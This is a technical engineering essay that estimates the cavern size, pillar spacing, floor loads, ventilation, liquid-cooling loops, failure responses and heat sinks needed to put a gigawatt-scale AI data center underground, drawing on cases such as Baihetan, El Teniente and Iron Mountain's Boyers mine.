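One of the layers at Baihetan runs through the main hall on the left bank. It is only about 20 cm thick and consists of tuff, a rock made of volcanic ash, mixed with clay and rock fragments. *A case study on the stability of a big underground powerhouse cavern* (Zou, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes the nine years of work spent dealing with it.

The layer has about 3% of the cohesion of the surrounding basalt and far less friction, so the rock above could slide along it. In a 2011 computer model, that rock slid toward the open hall as the excavation went deeper. The downstream wall moved by up to 125 mm, and the two sides of the layer slipped past each other by 60 to 70 mm.

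In 2014 and 2015, before the main excavation reached the layer, crews replaced part of it with concrete. They dug tunnels 6 m wide and 6 m high along the layer, about 13 m behind the future wall, and filled them. The concrete resists sliding between the rock above the layer and the rock below. The distance from the wall was a compromise, because concrete too far back would not restrain the rock near the hall, and the moving rock could shear off concrete placed too close.

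When the excavation exposed the layer in 2017, an instrument beside the hall recorded up to 53 mm of slip. The wall moved 105 mm in total and barely moved after July 2018. Both figures are close to the predictions for the treated rock. Some of the concrete cracked, but cutting its strength to a third in a further simulation added less than 5 mm of movement.

Zhang reports that the high wall moved only 38 mm, but does not give the place or date of the measurement. The 105 mm figure comes from an identified instrument with a three-year record, so it is safer to design around. The benefit of the treatment is less certain than the movement. Zou and colleagues estimate that it reduces slip by 10 to 20 mm, but they modelled the untreated case and did not measure it.

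A layer narrower than a server rack thus influenced the design of a hall 438 m long. Data center planners would have more ways to avoid such a layer. A hydropower station has to connect to its dam and river, while a computing hall can be shorter, face another direction or move a few hundred meters into better rock. Wang and Zhang list instability of the high side walls among the main dangers at Baihetan, but a hall with two floors of racks would need walls less than a fifth as high.

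### Pillars between caverns

Caverns built side by side need thick walls of rock, called pillars, between them. Each cavern adds load to the rock beside it. If two caverns are too close, the pillar between them takes extra load from both and can bulge into the open space on either side.

At Baihetan, 60.65 m of rock separates each main hall from the neighboring transformer cavern, which is 21 m wide. Zhang gives this as 1.96 times the span, compared with 1.55 to 1.70 at similar projects. Zhang's ratio implies a span of 31 m, presumably the hall's width below its crane supports; the full 34 m width would give 1.78. Zou and colleagues found that slip along the weak layer almost disappeared beyond about one cavern width from the hall, which supports this kind of spacing.

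For caverns 25 m wide, pillar-to-cavern width ratios of 1.55 to 1.96 give pillars of 39 to 49 m. Low caverns in good rock probably need less, because the ratios come from much taller halls under high stress. SINTEF, a Norwegian research organization, describes a new water treatment plant in Oslo with six large caverns in a relatively small area, the biggest about 26 m wide and 43 m high. The plant's planners expected complicated work and intended to use heavy support. Six caverns, each 25 m wide and 300 m long, with 45 m pillars between them, would take up a block of rock 375 m wide and 300 m long, or about 11 hectares.

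A 45 m pillar would also put neighboring caverns 70 m apart from center to center, beyond the roughly 50 m reach of the optical links normally used in the first layer of switches. Each hall would need its own first-layer switches, and longer links would connect the halls through cross-tunnels.

A room-and-pillar mine is one very large, low space with pillars throughout, rather than a few wide halls. Miners dig a grid of rooms in a flat bed of limestone, salt or another mineral and leave blocks of it standing to hold up the roof. For example, rooms 12 m wide with pillars 12 m square would leave three quarters of the area open. At that ratio, a gigawatt case that needs 70,000 to 105,000 square meters would fit on a single level in 9 to 14 hectares of mine, about as much ground as the new caverns would take up.

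Reusing a mine has the large advantage that the digging is already done, but the space was laid out for mining. Pillars interrupt rows of racks and make pipes and cables longer, and a low ceiling may leave no space for pipes above the cabinets. The roof may also be less safe than a data center requires. In rock with a Q of 10, a permanent mine opening with an ESR of 1.6 could be 8 m wide without support. If the data center had to meet the power-station value of 1.0, the limit would be 5 m. An operator might therefore have to bolt a roof that has stood unsupported for decades, and would also have to check that the pillars have not weakened with age.

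### Floor space for a gigawatt

The gigawatt case has 7,000 rack places, which take up 35,000 square meters at 5 square meters each. Power and cooling equipment takes perhaps another one to two times that area, so the total is 70,000 to 105,000 square meters.

The 5 square meters per cabinet are generous. A cabinet covers only 0.64 square meters, or about 1.4 with its share of the aisles in front and behind, if these are 1.2 m wide. The rest is for coolant pumping units, main corridors, and room to move cabinets in and out. The allowance for power and cooling is less certain, because a partly buried site could need less and a fully buried one more.

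A two-storey cavern 25 m wide provides 50 square meters of floor per meter of length, so the total floor area requires 1.4 to 2.1 km of cavern. If drains, pipes and walkways take up 1.5 m along each wall, the usable width falls to 22 m and the required length rises to 1.6 to 2.4 km. Either way, four to six caverns as long as a Baihetan hall would be enough.

If each storey is 6 m high and the arched roof rises another 5 m in the middle, the cross-section is 25 × 12 + ⅔ × 25 × 5 ≈ 380 square meters. Over 1.4 to 2.1 km, that gives about 540,000 to 800,000 cubic meters. At Hyper-Kamiokande, access tunnels and side rooms added about half the volume of the main cavern. The same proportion here would bring the total to between 0.8 and 1.2 million cubic meters, or 3 to 5% of the excavation at Baihetan.

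The main caverns alone would have about half the volume of one Baihetan hall, which Asaoka and colleagues estimate at roughly 1.3 million cubic meters. The 200 MW case is a fifth of the size. It needs caverns with a total length of 280 to 420 m and a volume of 110,000 to 160,000 cubic meters, excluding access tunnels, which is about the volume of the hockey hall at Gjøvik.

These lengths depend on the power per rack but aren't proportional to it, because the power and cooling equipment has to handle the same gigawatt whatever each rack draws. The table keeps the area for that equipment at 35,000 to 70,000 square meters and changes only the power per rack. The racks together draw 910 MW in every row.

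| Power per rack | Racks | Floor for racks | Total floor | Cavern length, two storeys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kW (conventional) | 91,000 | 455,000 m² | 490,000–525,000 m² | 9.8–10.5 km |
| 130 kW (current AI) | 7,000 | 35,000 m² | 70,000–105,000 m² | 1.4–2.1 km |
| 300 kW | 3,000 | 15,000 m² | 50,000–85,000 m² | 1.0–1.7 km |
| 600 kW | 1,500 | 7,500 m² | 42,500–77,500 m² | 0.9–1.6 km |

Replacing conventional racks with current AI racks shortens the caverns by a factor of five to seven. Going to 600 kW per rack, as NVIDIA first planned for Kyber, would shorten them by only another 25% to 40%, and perhaps less if the heavier racks need wider aisles. At that density, power and cooling equipment would take up most of the floor, so moving it to the surface would save more digging than packing the chips more tightly.

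Even the 10 km needed for conventional racks is less than 5% of the 217 km excavated at Baihetan. Lack of space would therefore not rule out a gigawatt facility underground, as long as the site has several hundred meters of sound rock in each direction.

### What the floors have to carry

A rack weighing 1.5 tonnes on a base of 0.7 square meters presses on the floor with 1,500 × 9.81 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 21,000 pascals, or 21 kilopascals (kPa). One kilopascal is about the pressure of 100 kg spread over a square meter. The current NVIDIA rack, at an estimated 1.36 tonnes on 0.64 square meters, also exerts about 21 kPa.

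Ordinary buildings would struggle to carry these racks. American codes typically require an office floor to carry about 2.4 kPa, a computer room 4.8 kPa and a heavy storage warehouse 12 kPa. Those figures are averages over a wide area, so a rack's weight should be averaged over its share of the aisle as well as the floor beneath it. Over that 1.4 square meters, a rack exerts about 11 kPa, which is more than four times the office figure and close to the warehouse figure.

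A concrete slab on sound rock carries such loads easily. Common structural concrete withstands around 30 MPa, more than a thousand times the average pressure under a rack. The rack's weight is concentrated on its feet, but even if each of its four feet covered only 25 square centimeters, the pressure under them would be 1.5 MPa, a twentieth of the concrete's strength.

Excavation also removes far more load from the rock below than the racks add. The 15 m or so of rock that filled the cavern pressed on the floor level with about 400 kPa, nearly twenty times the pressure of a rack. Existing caverns also carry more weight than the 7,000 racks of the gigawatt case, which would weigh about 10,000 tonnes. Each generating unit at Baihetan weighs more than 8,000 tonnes, according to Wang and Zhang, so the eight in one hall weigh more than 64,000 tonnes. At Hyper-Kamiokande, 71 m of water will press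 on the bottom of the detector's tank with about 700 kPa.

Some mines have floors of soft shale or clay, which can swell or lose strength when wet. If the floor rises unevenly, it could strain the rigid pipes and busbars connecting the racks. The weight of the racks would contribute little to this problem. The operator would need to keep the floor dry, remove the worst material and pour a thicker slab.

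A steel pipe 60 cm in diameter holds about 280 kg of water per meter and weighs another 140 kg, so a supply pipe and a return pipe side by side weigh about 850 kg per meter. This load is insignificant on the rock floor. If the pipes hang below an upper storey and the beams spread their weight over a strip 3 m wide, they add nearly 3 kPa.

Batteries load the floor about as heavily as racks do. A 2-tonne cabinet occupying one square meter would exert a pressure of 20 kPa on the floor. The total weight of the batteries depends on how long they have to supply the site. Supplying 1,000 MW for five minutes takes 83 MWh. At an assumed 100 watt-hours per kilogram for complete cabinets, the batteries would weigh about 830 tonnes, less than a tenth as much as the racks.

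An upper steel storey with racks and pipes thus needs to carry about 14 kPa, somewhat more than a heavy warehouse floor. Deep beams and closely spaced columns can support this load. With columns on a 6 m grid, each would carry 36 square meters of floor, or about 50 tonnes of equipment plus the weight of the floor. The pressure under a footing of one square meter would be similar to the water pressure at Hyper-Kamiokande. The columns would take up some floor space, and the frame should not be fixed rigidly to the cavern walls, which can keep moving for months after digging ends.

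All 7,000 racks could stand on the slab, because they need 35,000 square meters and each storey has between 35,000 and 52,500. Lighter electrical and ventilation equipment could go on the steel floor above. In the larger layout, the lower storey would also have 17,500 square meters left for the batteries, transformers and pumps.

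## Can the heat be carried out of the caverns?

Water could carry a gigawatt of heat out of a cavern in pipes that fit inside two or three ordinary tunnels. Air would need more than a hundred tunnels going in and as many coming out. One formula gives both results:

heat removed = density × specific heat × flow × temperature rise

A cubic meter of air has a mass of about 1.2 kg (its density), and warming one kilogram of it by 1°C takes 1,005 joules (its specific heat). A cubic meter of water has a mass of about 1,000 kg, and one kilogram takes 4,180 joules to warm by the same amount. For the same rise in temperature and the same flow, or volume per second, water therefore carries about 3,500 times as much heat as air.

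For the gigawatt case, with air that warms by 15°C or water that warms by 10°C, the flows are:

air: 1,000,000,000 ÷ (1.2 × 1,005 × 15) ≈ 55,000 m³/s

water: 1,000,000,000 ÷ (1,000 × 4,180 × 10) ≈ 24 m³/s

| | Gigawatt case | 200 MW case |
|---|---|---|
| Air flow | 55,000 m³/s | 11,000 m³/s |
| Tunnel cross-section at 10 m/s | 5,500 m² | 1,100 m² |
| Water flow | 24 m³/s | 4.8 m³/s |
| Pipe cross-section at 2 m/s | 12 m² | 2.4 m² |
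| Number of pipes 1 m in diameter | 15 | 3 |

The areas are for flow in one direction only, so the exhaust air or returning water needs an equal area. A partly buried site that releases 770 MW underground would need about a quarter less of everything.

### Ventilation alone

No mine or road tunnel moves anything like 55,000 m³/s of air. The planned flow for an expansion of El Teniente, a copper mine in Chile, was about 4,000 m³/s (Acuña and Soto, 2014, *Theoretical determination of the number of adits and cross-sectional area*). The planned flow for Resolution, a proposed copper mine in Arizona, was about 3,470 m³/s, in line with other mines of the same type (Bluhm, Moreby and colleagues, 2012, *Resolution Copper Mine Pre-Feasibility Study Refrigeration and Ventilation Strategy*). The Gotthard road tunnel in Switzerland can take in up to 2,150 m³/s of fresh air and expel as much, according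 to the trade magazine Tunnels and Tunnelling.

The gigawatt case would need nearly 14 times El Teniente's planned flow of 4,000 m³/s. If that planned flow had to carry away the whole gigawatt, the air would leave about 207°C hotter than it entered. In the 200 MW case, it would leave 41°C hotter, which is unpleasant but not absurd.

El Teniente's planners first intended to bring the air in through eight tunnels, each 7 m wide, 7 m high and carrying 500 m³/s. The gigawatt case would need 110 such tunnels for intake and 110 for exhaust. At the 2.2 km length that Acuña and Soto assume, these would total 480 km, more than twice the combined length of all the tunnels, shafts and caverns at Baihetan.

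Blowing the air faster through fewer tunnels would reduce the digging, but the fans would soon use more power than the computers. Mine engineers calculate the pressure that fans must supply with Atkinson's equation:

pressure = k × L × Per × Q² ÷ A³

Here k represents the roughness of the walls, L is the tunnel's length, Per its perimeter, A its cross-section and Q the flow. Doubling the flow doubles the speed, and friction rises with the square of the speed, so the pressure quadruples. Fan power is pressure times flow, divided by the fan's efficiency, so it rises eightfold.

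With Acuña and Soto's figures for one tunnel, the pressure drop is 0.0093 × 2,200 × 24.08 × 500² ÷ 44.6³ ≈ 1,390 pascals. Moving 500 m³/s against it takes 0.69 MW, or about 1 MW of electricity if the fans are 70% efficient. Eight tunnels would use about 8 MW to move 4,000 m³/s. Forcing 55,000 m³/s through the same eight, 13.75 times the flow, would take 13.75³ ≈ 2,600 times as much power, or roughly 20 GW, and the air would move at over 150 m/s.

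Wider tunnels help, because the cross-section is cubed in the equation. Acuña and Soto compared the cost of digging with 50 years of electricity and found that three tunnels of 11 by 11 m could replace seven of the smaller ones at a lower total cost, though the rock at El Teniente limited the width to 9 m. But the best air speed stayed between about 9.5 and 11 m/s at every size. The gigawatt case would therefore need roughly the same total area however the designers divided it.

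Other designs support the assumption of 10 m/s. *Road Tunnel Ventilation Systems* (Sturm, 2019) gives 8 to 10 m/s as the internationally recognized maximum air speed along a road tunnel in normal operation. The limit is for fire safety, so it need not apply where nobody goes. At Resolution, Bluhm and colleagues planned 11.4 m/s in two large intake tunnels closed to most people and vehicles, and up to about 20 m/s at the top of the exhaust shafts.

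Even at a sensible air speed, the 220 tunnels would need about 220 MW of fans, more than a fifth of the site's electricity. Shorter tunnels would need proportionally less, but the estimate leaves out bends, entrances and the resistance of the computer halls. Scaling up from the Gotthard tunnel, which has 23 MW of installed ventilation, gives about 590 MW. This is a rough comparison because the Gotthard system has to distribute air along a very long road and installed power exceeds normal use. *Development of and production update for the Grasberg Block Cave mine* (Brannon, Beard and colleagues, 2020) reports four main fans of 5 MW each at Grasberg, a working mine in Indonesia, with a fifth to follow.

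Cost alone might not rule out the tunnels. At Acuña and Soto's price of $24.5 million each, 220 of them would cost $5.4 billion, while Epoch AI puts the construction and computing equipment at Abilene at $32 billion. Moving enough air through the racks is a harder problem. A 130 kW rack would need 7.2 m³/s of air, which would have to enter at more than 5 m/s even if the whole front were open. Metal trays full of components block most of the front, and the power needed by the small fans inside would rise as steeply with airflow as it does for the large fans in the tunnels. Letting the air warm by 30°C would halve the required flow, but both the racks and the tunnels would still be impractical in the gigawatt case.

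### From the chip to the surface

Liquid cooling moves the heat through a chain of separate loops. In the first, coolant runs through narrow channels in a metal plate pressed against each chip and carries the heat away. For the Rubin generation, NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* describes a coolant of 75% water and 25% propylene glycol, a common antifreeze. The coolant enters at up to 45°C and leaves at about 55°C, the same 10°C rise as in the calculation above.

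Small tubes join the plates to a manifold, a vertical pipe at the back of the rack with a branch for each tray. Flexible hoses connect the manifold to larger pipes along the row. According to Equinix's *The Infrastructure Behind AI* (2026), these branches have temperature and flow sensors and valves that hold the flow steady when the pressure changes elsewhere. The hoses typically end in quick-disconnect couplings, so technicians can disconnect a rack from the loop without draining the row.

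The row's pipes lead to a coolant distribution unit, which contains pumps and a heat exchanger. In the exchanger, coolant from the racks flows along one side of thin metal walls and water from a larger loop flows along the other. Heat crosses the metal, but the liquids never mix. Separating them keeps dirt out of the narrow channels on the chips and limits how much liquid a leak in a rack can spill. One unit typically handles a few hundred kilowatts to a few megawatts, so the gigawatt case would need hundreds of units.

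The larger loop collects heat from all the units in a cavern and carries it to the shaft or access tunnel. From there, the water either continues to the surface or transfers its heat to another loop that does. The heat then passes into the final heat sink.

A larger temperature rise would reduce the 24 m³/s flow. In Lenovo's current rack, water that arrives at 25°C can warm by nearly 30°C. If the entire site could use that rise, the flow would fall to about 8 m³/s and the total cross-section of the supply pipes to about 4 m². The operator would then need a final heat sink that can provide 25°C water all year.

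All the equipment up to the distribution unit is the same as in a surface building, and the industry has growing experience with it. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2* notes that direct liquid cooling was long confined to government supercomputers and Google's own AI systems. DCD's *How liquid cooling impacts uptime thinking* reports that the data center company NTT had nearly 200 MW of liquid-cooled capacity in operation, about as much as the whole 200 MW case. Bruno Berti, an NTT executive, told DCD that these deployments had not had any major failures. NTT has an interest in presenting its record favorably, but Epoch AI also describes liquid cooling as the normal method in modern AI data centers, the largest of which now exceed a gigawatt. An underground site adds a longer and possibly much steeper route for the pipes.

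### The heat that still enters the air

Liquid cooling would not capture all the heat. At Lenovo's figure of 18 kW per rack, the 5,200 accelerator racks that a gigawatt can realistically supply would release about 94 MW into the air. Network and storage equipment outside those racks uses about another 95 MW, much of it in fan-cooled machines. Including losses from nearby transformers and converters, a reasonable estimate of the heat entering the air is 100 to 200 MW, or 10 to 20% of the gigawatt.

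Removing even this much heat by ventilation would take 5,500 to 11,000 m³/s of air, still more than the largest mines use. However, water-fed air coolers can collect the heat inside the cavern, so it does not have to leave as warm air. A fan blows warm air across a coil of pipes carrying cool water, and the cooled air returns to the machines. Some designs mount the coil in the rack's back door.

A rack that releases 18 kW needs only about 1 m³/s of air through its cooler. The air recirculates over a few meters, so it meets little resistance and needs no tunnel. To remove 200 MW of heat, the coils need 4.8 m³/s of water that warms by 10°C, which is a fifth of the total flow already calculated for the gigawatt case.

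Mines have long used such coolers, though usually to remove heat that comes from the rock. At Resolution, where the rock is 80°C at a depth of 2,000 m, Bluhm and colleagues planned 127 MW of air coolers. Most would chill the air at the surface before it went down the shafts, and about 30 MW would work underground. For comparison, they list 15 MW at Palabora, a South African mine. Resolution's figure is planned rather than measured in operation, but it shows that mining engineers consider air cooling on this scale practical.

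The air coolers need colder water than the chips. Water at 45°C can cool a chip, but it would heat a hall kept at 30 or 35°C. The air coolers need their own supply, perhaps at 20 to 25°C, which in a warm climate requires chillers. In Bluhm and colleagues' surface plant, compressors drawing 16.8 MW remove 95 MW of heat. At the same ratio, removing 200 MW of heat from the air would take about 35 MW of compressor power. This could be more electricity than it takes to remove the rest of the heat, even though the air carries the smaller share. NVIDIA's Rubin racks, which have no fans, would avoid much of this air-cooling load, though storage and electrical equipment would still warm the air.

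People need very little fresh air by comparison. Mines plan on roughly 0.03 m³/s for each worker, so 500 people would need about 15 m³/s. Mines use large airflows mainly to remove heat, dust and diesel exhaust. Bluhm and colleagues allow 25 kg of air a second, or about 21 m³/s, for a single 256 kW diesel loader, which would be enough for about 700 workers.

A computing cavern can use electric vehicles and has no blasting once construction ends. Its operator would still want to replace the air regularly so that fumes from a leaking cooling system or overheated equipment do not build up. Changing a million cubic meters of air every three hours takes about 93 m³/s, which one modest tunnel can supply. That air would carry away less than 2 MW of heat if it warmed by 15°C, and it would also bring in moisture. Clearing smoke from a fire would briefly require a larger flow, and putting backup generators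 underground would require much more air.

### Depth, pumps and spare capacity

Each 100 m of height in a water-filled pipe adds about 10 bar of pressure at the bottom, or ten times the pressure of the atmosphere. At the bottom of a loop that rises 300 m to the surface, the pressure is about 30 bar even with the pumps off. The cooling hoses and plates in a rack normally work at a few bar and would burst.

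The solution is a heat exchanger at the bottom of the shaft, built to withstand high pressure on one side. The loop from the surface ends there, and a separate low-pressure loop carries water around the cavern. Ordinary steel pipe is strong enough for the shaft. Assuming a stress of 150 MPa in the steel, a pipe 1 m in diameter needs a wall about 10 mm thick to hold 30 bar, and about 33 mm thick to hold the pressure at a depth of 1,000 m.

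Heat flows only from warmer water to cooler water, so each exchanger needs a temperature difference between its two sides. If that difference is 4°C, racks that accept coolant at 45°C need 41°C water from the cavern loop, which needs 37°C water from the surface. Dividing a 1,000 m drop into four loops to keep each below 25 bar would add three exchangers and lower the required supply temperature to 25°C. Outdoor radiators cannot provide that on a warm day without chillers, so a deep site is probably better off with one loop of thick-walled pipes than several loops of thinner ones.

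The extra pressure in the cooling loop depends on the loop's height, not on the thickness of rock overhead. A cavern inside a mountain can have 300 m of rock above it and still lie level with a valley outside, so pipes running to that valley through a horizontal tunnel would have almost no extra pressure. Pipes running up the deep vertical shaft of an old mine could not avoid it.

In a closed loop, the weight of the water going down balances the weight of the water coming up, so the pumps only have to overcome friction. With 2 km of 1 m diameter pipe in each direction, the friction loss is about 1.2 bar at 2 m/s. If exchangers, valves and bends bring the total to 3 bar, pumps with 75% efficiency would need 24 m³/s × 300,000 Pa ÷ 0.75 ≈ 9.6 MW. Two or three such loops in series would use 20 to 30 MW, or 2 to 3% of the site's power.

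An open system, which lets water run down into the cavern and then lifts it back out, would be far worse, because raising 24 m³/s by 300 m takes about 94 MW. Mines lift their drainage water this way, but in much smaller amounts. *Update on the Grasberg and Kucing Liar block cave mines* (Beard, Lara Moran and colleagues, 2024) gives a design capacity of 1.26 m³/s for Grasberg's main pumping system, a nineteenth of the flow in the gigawatt case. It also reports that the water has carried more solids than expected, which has raised maintenance costs and hurt performance. A closed loop of clean water largely avoids this problem. Still, 24 m³/s is small by the standards of large underground waterworks. Each 1,000 MW turbine at the Baihetan hydropower plant, with a drop of about 200 m, passes more than 500 m³/s.

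Pumps and exchangers fail, and pipes need repair, so the site needs spare capacity. One arrangement would have four independent loops, each able to carry a third of the heat, so that any one could stop without reducing the computing load. This arrangement would need a third more pipe area, 16 m² in each direction instead of 12. The loops should run through at least two separate tunnels, because a rockfall or fire in a shared tunnel could disable all four.

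Spare cooling capacity matters more with liquid than with air. The Uptime Institute, which studies data center reliability, warns that one failure in a liquid system can affect several machines. In synchronous training, losing even a few racks stops the entire run until the operator restarts it from a saved copy without them.

A broken pipe is a particular danger below ground because all the water above the break can drain out through it. A 2 km pipe that is 1 m in diameter holds about 1,600 cubic meters, enough to cover 35,000 square meters of floor to a depth of 4 or 5 cm. Automatic valves can limit the spill. Putting the high-pressure pipes and exchangers in a separate chamber, lower than the computer halls and with its own drain, also helps.

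### If the cooling stops

If every pump stopped while the gigawatt of equipment kept running, the equipment would add a billion joules of heat to the air each second. A million cubic meters of air weighs 1,200 tonnes and takes about 1.2 billion joules to warm by 1°C, so it would warm by about 0.8°C a second and go from 25°C to 60°C in 42 seconds. The main caverns for the gigawatt case hold only 540,000 to 800,000 cubic meters, so the rate would be 1.0 to 1.5°C a second, not counting the air in the access tunnels. The rock would barely slow the warming, because the walls would absorb only a few percent of the heat even if the air were 30°C warmer than the rock.

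The chips would overheat first. Vertiv's *Why your liquid cooling investment needs dedicated power protection* says a powerful chip can reach its temperature limit in under a second, while Schneider Electric's *Liquid cooling failures in AI data centers* (2026) says it takes seconds. Both companies sell equipment to prevent such failures, but a simple estimate supports the longer figure. A chip drawing 1,400 watts would warm half a kilogram of copper by about 7°C a second, and the coolant trapped in the plate would slow this a little. Berti also told DCD that operators have much less time to respond than they do with air cooling. The Uptime Institute (2023) could still say that cooling failures were tolerable for minutes rather than seconds.

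No operator can diagnose a cooling fault in time, so sensors must cut power to the racks automatically when the coolant stops flowing. If the shutdown takes five seconds, a million cubic meters of cavern air warms by at most 4°C. The training run loses the progress made since its last saved checkpoint.

A power cut is more dangerous if batteries keep the computers running but not the pumps than if both stop together. Vertiv says that most liquid cooling installations have no dedicated backup power for cooling. Adding it would be cheap compared with the rest of the site, because pumps drawing 30 MW need 2.5 MWh to run for five minutes, 3% of what the whole site would need over the same period.

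If the coolers on the surface fail but the pumps keep running, the operator has more time because the supply pipe still holds cool water. In a 2 km pipe, water moving at 2 m/s takes nearly 17 minutes to reach the cavern. A site close to its coolers can get the same protection from a tank. Cundall's *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling* describes tanks of chilled water that slow the rise in temperature while chillers restart. Five minutes of cooling for the gigawatt case would take about 7,200 cubic meters of water, enough to fill a 19 m length of a cavern 25 m wide.

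If the air coolers alone failed, 100 to 200 MW of heat would warm a million cubic meters of air by 5 to 10°C a minute. A hall at 30°C would reach 45°C in one and a half to three minutes. That is enough time to start spare fans or shut the machines down in an orderly way, but technicians at the far end of a 400 m hall would have to stop work and leave immediately.

The air in the hall can keep warming after the computers shut down. The hall contains thousands of tonnes of metal at around 50°C, which holds more than three times as much heat per degree as the surrounding air. Without cooling, the metal could slowly heat the air above 40°C. Some of the air coolers therefore need backup power too.

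## What could absorb the heat?

A large river, the sea or the open air can absorb a gigawatt for as long as a training run lasts. The rock around the caverns can't, although operators often promote underground sites as naturally cool. Rock stays cool because almost nothing heats it, but the machines would warm it up, and it passes heat on very slowly.

### How much heat rock absorbs

The rock at Forsmark in Sweden averages 11.6°C at a depth of 500 m, according to SKB, the company that plans to bury the country's spent nuclear fuel there. A hall at 40°C would be nearly 30°C warmer, so heat would flow into its walls. The first few centimeters of rock would warm quickly, and the flow would then weaken because further heat would have to cross rock that was already warm.

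For a wall held at a constant temperature, the heat flow per square meter, or flux, is:

flux = k × ΔT ÷ √(π × α × t)

Here k is the conductivity of the rock, ΔT is how much warmer the wall is than the rock deep behind it, and t is the time since heating began. The diffusivity α, which is conductivity divided by heat capacity per cubic meter, describes how fast warmth spreads. With typical values for hard rock (k = 3 W/m·K and α = 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ m²/s) and a wall 30°C warmer than the rock, the flux after 90 days is:

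3 × 30 ÷ √(3.14 × 0.0000013 × 7,776,000) ≈ 16 W/m²

At that rate, absorbing a gigawatt would take about 63 square kilometers of wall. The flux is higher at the start, and its average over the 90 days is exactly twice the final value, which halves the required area to 31 square kilometers.

Neither area quite fits a computing site, which releases heat at a steady rate instead of holding its walls at a steady temperature. Azad, Mustafa and Arif (2009), in *Analytic solutions of initial-boundary-value problems of transient conduction using symmetries*, derive the standard solutions for both situations. With a steady flux, the wall's temperature rises as follows:

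ΔT = (2 × flux ÷ k) × √(α × t ÷ π)

If the wall reaches 30°C above its starting temperature only on day 90, it can absorb a constant 25 W/m² until then. A gigawatt would then need 40 square kilometers of wall, the most favorable of the three estimates. Better data, from SKB's work at Forsmark, raise the flux only to 26 W/m². SKB estimates a conductivity of 3.55 W/m·K for the main rock there and reports a heat capacity of 2.06 megajoules per cubic meter per degree.

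The caverns in the gigawatt case have far less surface. A hall 25 m wide with walls 12 m high has about 77 m of floor, walls and roof per meter of length, so 1.4 to 2.1 km of cavern has 110,000 to 160,000 square meters. That surface could absorb 3 to 4 MW, less than half a percent of the heat. Rock around a cavern absorbs more heat than rock behind a flat wall, because the heat spreads out as it moves away, but at this size the gain is only about a quarter.

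Baihetan's 217 km of tunnels, shafts and caverns have an average cross-section of about 115 square meters, which implies a perimeter of roughly 40 m and a total surface of nearly 9 square kilometers. They could absorb about 220 MW for 90 days, which is enough for the 200 MW case, but even they would be too small for a much larger load.

Rock could store the heat, but it absorbs heat too slowly. A block of rock 500 m on each side could hold all the heat from a 90-day gigawatt run if every part of it warmed by 30°C. But in 90 days, most of the heat would get only a few meters into the rock.

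The heat also leaves slowly. By the same formula, a wall that warmed by 30°C during a run would still be 12°C above its original temperature 90 days after the machines stopped, and 7°C above it after a year. A second run would therefore start with warmer walls.

Over a longer period, the clay around London's Underground has warmed. The railway advertised itself in its early days as a place to keep cool, but its deep lines are now known for their heat. Sadokierski and Thiffeault (2007), in *Heat Transfer in Underground Rail Tunnels*, modelled a tunnel like those of the Piccadilly line. They found that after a lasting change in air temperature, the wall's surface comes within 1% of its final temperature in about 5 to 50 days, depending on how fast the air moves. Blowing more air over a warm wall would achieve little, because the ground behind it limits the heat flow.

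### Where cool rock does help

The surrounding rock can cool very small loads in large spaces. A conventional 10 kW rack needs about 400 square meters of rock surface for a 90-day run, which many mine rooms have. One 130 kW AI rack needs 5,200 square meters, the surface of a tunnel 5 m wide, 5 m high and 260 m long. In the gigawatt case, each rack's share of the cavern surface could absorb only 400 to 600 watts.

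A permanent site can rely less on the surrounding rock to absorb its heat. Steady heating at about 12 W/m² produces a 30°C rise after one year, and 4 W/m² produces the same rise after ten years.

Iron Mountain tried to use this effect in Room 48, an experimental server room in its limestone mine at Boyers. Hot air from the racks rose through ceiling tiles to the rock roof, which was at about 13°C. An Iron Mountain engineer told Computerworld that limestone absorbs 1.5 British thermal units per square foot, but didn't give a time period. *The green IT stars of 2010* gives the figure per hour, which is equivalent to 4.7 W/m². That is plausible, because the steady-flux formula gives 4.6 W/m² after a year if the air is about 11°C warmer than the rock.

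However, the room could supply its servers with 200 watts per square foot, or about 2,150 W/m². At full load, each square meter of rock roof would absorb about 0.2% of the heat released below it. A conventional plant, which used water from a lake in the mine, did nearly all the cooling with chilled air. Room 48 used 10 to 15% less energy for cooling than the company's other data centers in the mine, which Computerworld attributes to a warmer setting for the returning air.

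Drilling wells into the rock is a more effective way to increase the contact area. The US Department of Energy's *From the Ground Up* (2026), a set of webinar slides, describes 1,728 wells, each 400 feet (122 m) deep, for a new hospital in Maryland. Water circulating in closed pipes will carry about 29 billion BTU of heat a year, an average of just under 1 MW. At that average, carrying a gigawatt would take more than 1,000 well fields of this size.

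For a single run, an operator could work the wells harder. A well far from its neighbors can release roughly this much heat into the rock per meter of depth:

4 × π × k × ΔT ÷ [ln(4 × α × t ÷ r²) − 0.58]

With a well radius r of 7.5 cm and the same rock, time and temperature rise as before, the result is about 136 watts per meter. A gigawatt would still need some 60,000 wells of the hospital's depth, and more in practice, because the pipes and filling inside each well also resist heat flow. The hospital also has the advantage of drawing heat back out of the ground in winter, whereas a computing site only adds heat.

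SKB faces the same limit with nuclear waste, which also gives off heat. It plans tunnels 40 m apart and designs the layout so that the clay around the waste canisters never exceeds 100°C.

### Water stored underground

Water absorbs heat much faster than rock because pumps can bring all of it to the heat exchangers. It has to be there in enormous quantities, though. A gigawatt over 90 days amounts to 7.8 × 10¹⁵ joules, so the volume of water that would warm by 30°C is:

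7.8 × 10¹⁵ ÷ (1,000 × 4,180 × 30) ≈ 62 million m³

That is two and a half times the total volume excavated at Baihetan, and about 80 to 115 times the volume of the gigawatt case's main caverns. The 200 MW case would need 12 million cubic meters. Digging a reservoir for either case makes no sense, so the water would have to be there already.

The mine at Boyers has such a reservoir on a small scale. The US Department of Energy's *Iron Mountain Data Centers* describes pumps that lift cool lake water into a heat exchanger, where it absorbs heat from the data center's own water loop before returning to the lake. Iron Mountain started the system in 2013 and enlarged it in 2015. In 2018 it added a chiller plant on the surface as a further safeguard and to save energy in winter.

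The Department's case study says the lake provides an "unlimited run time of cool water". The later webinar slides, which an Iron Mountain employee presented, are more cautious. They mention the surface plant and add that "the lake has a cooling capacity!"

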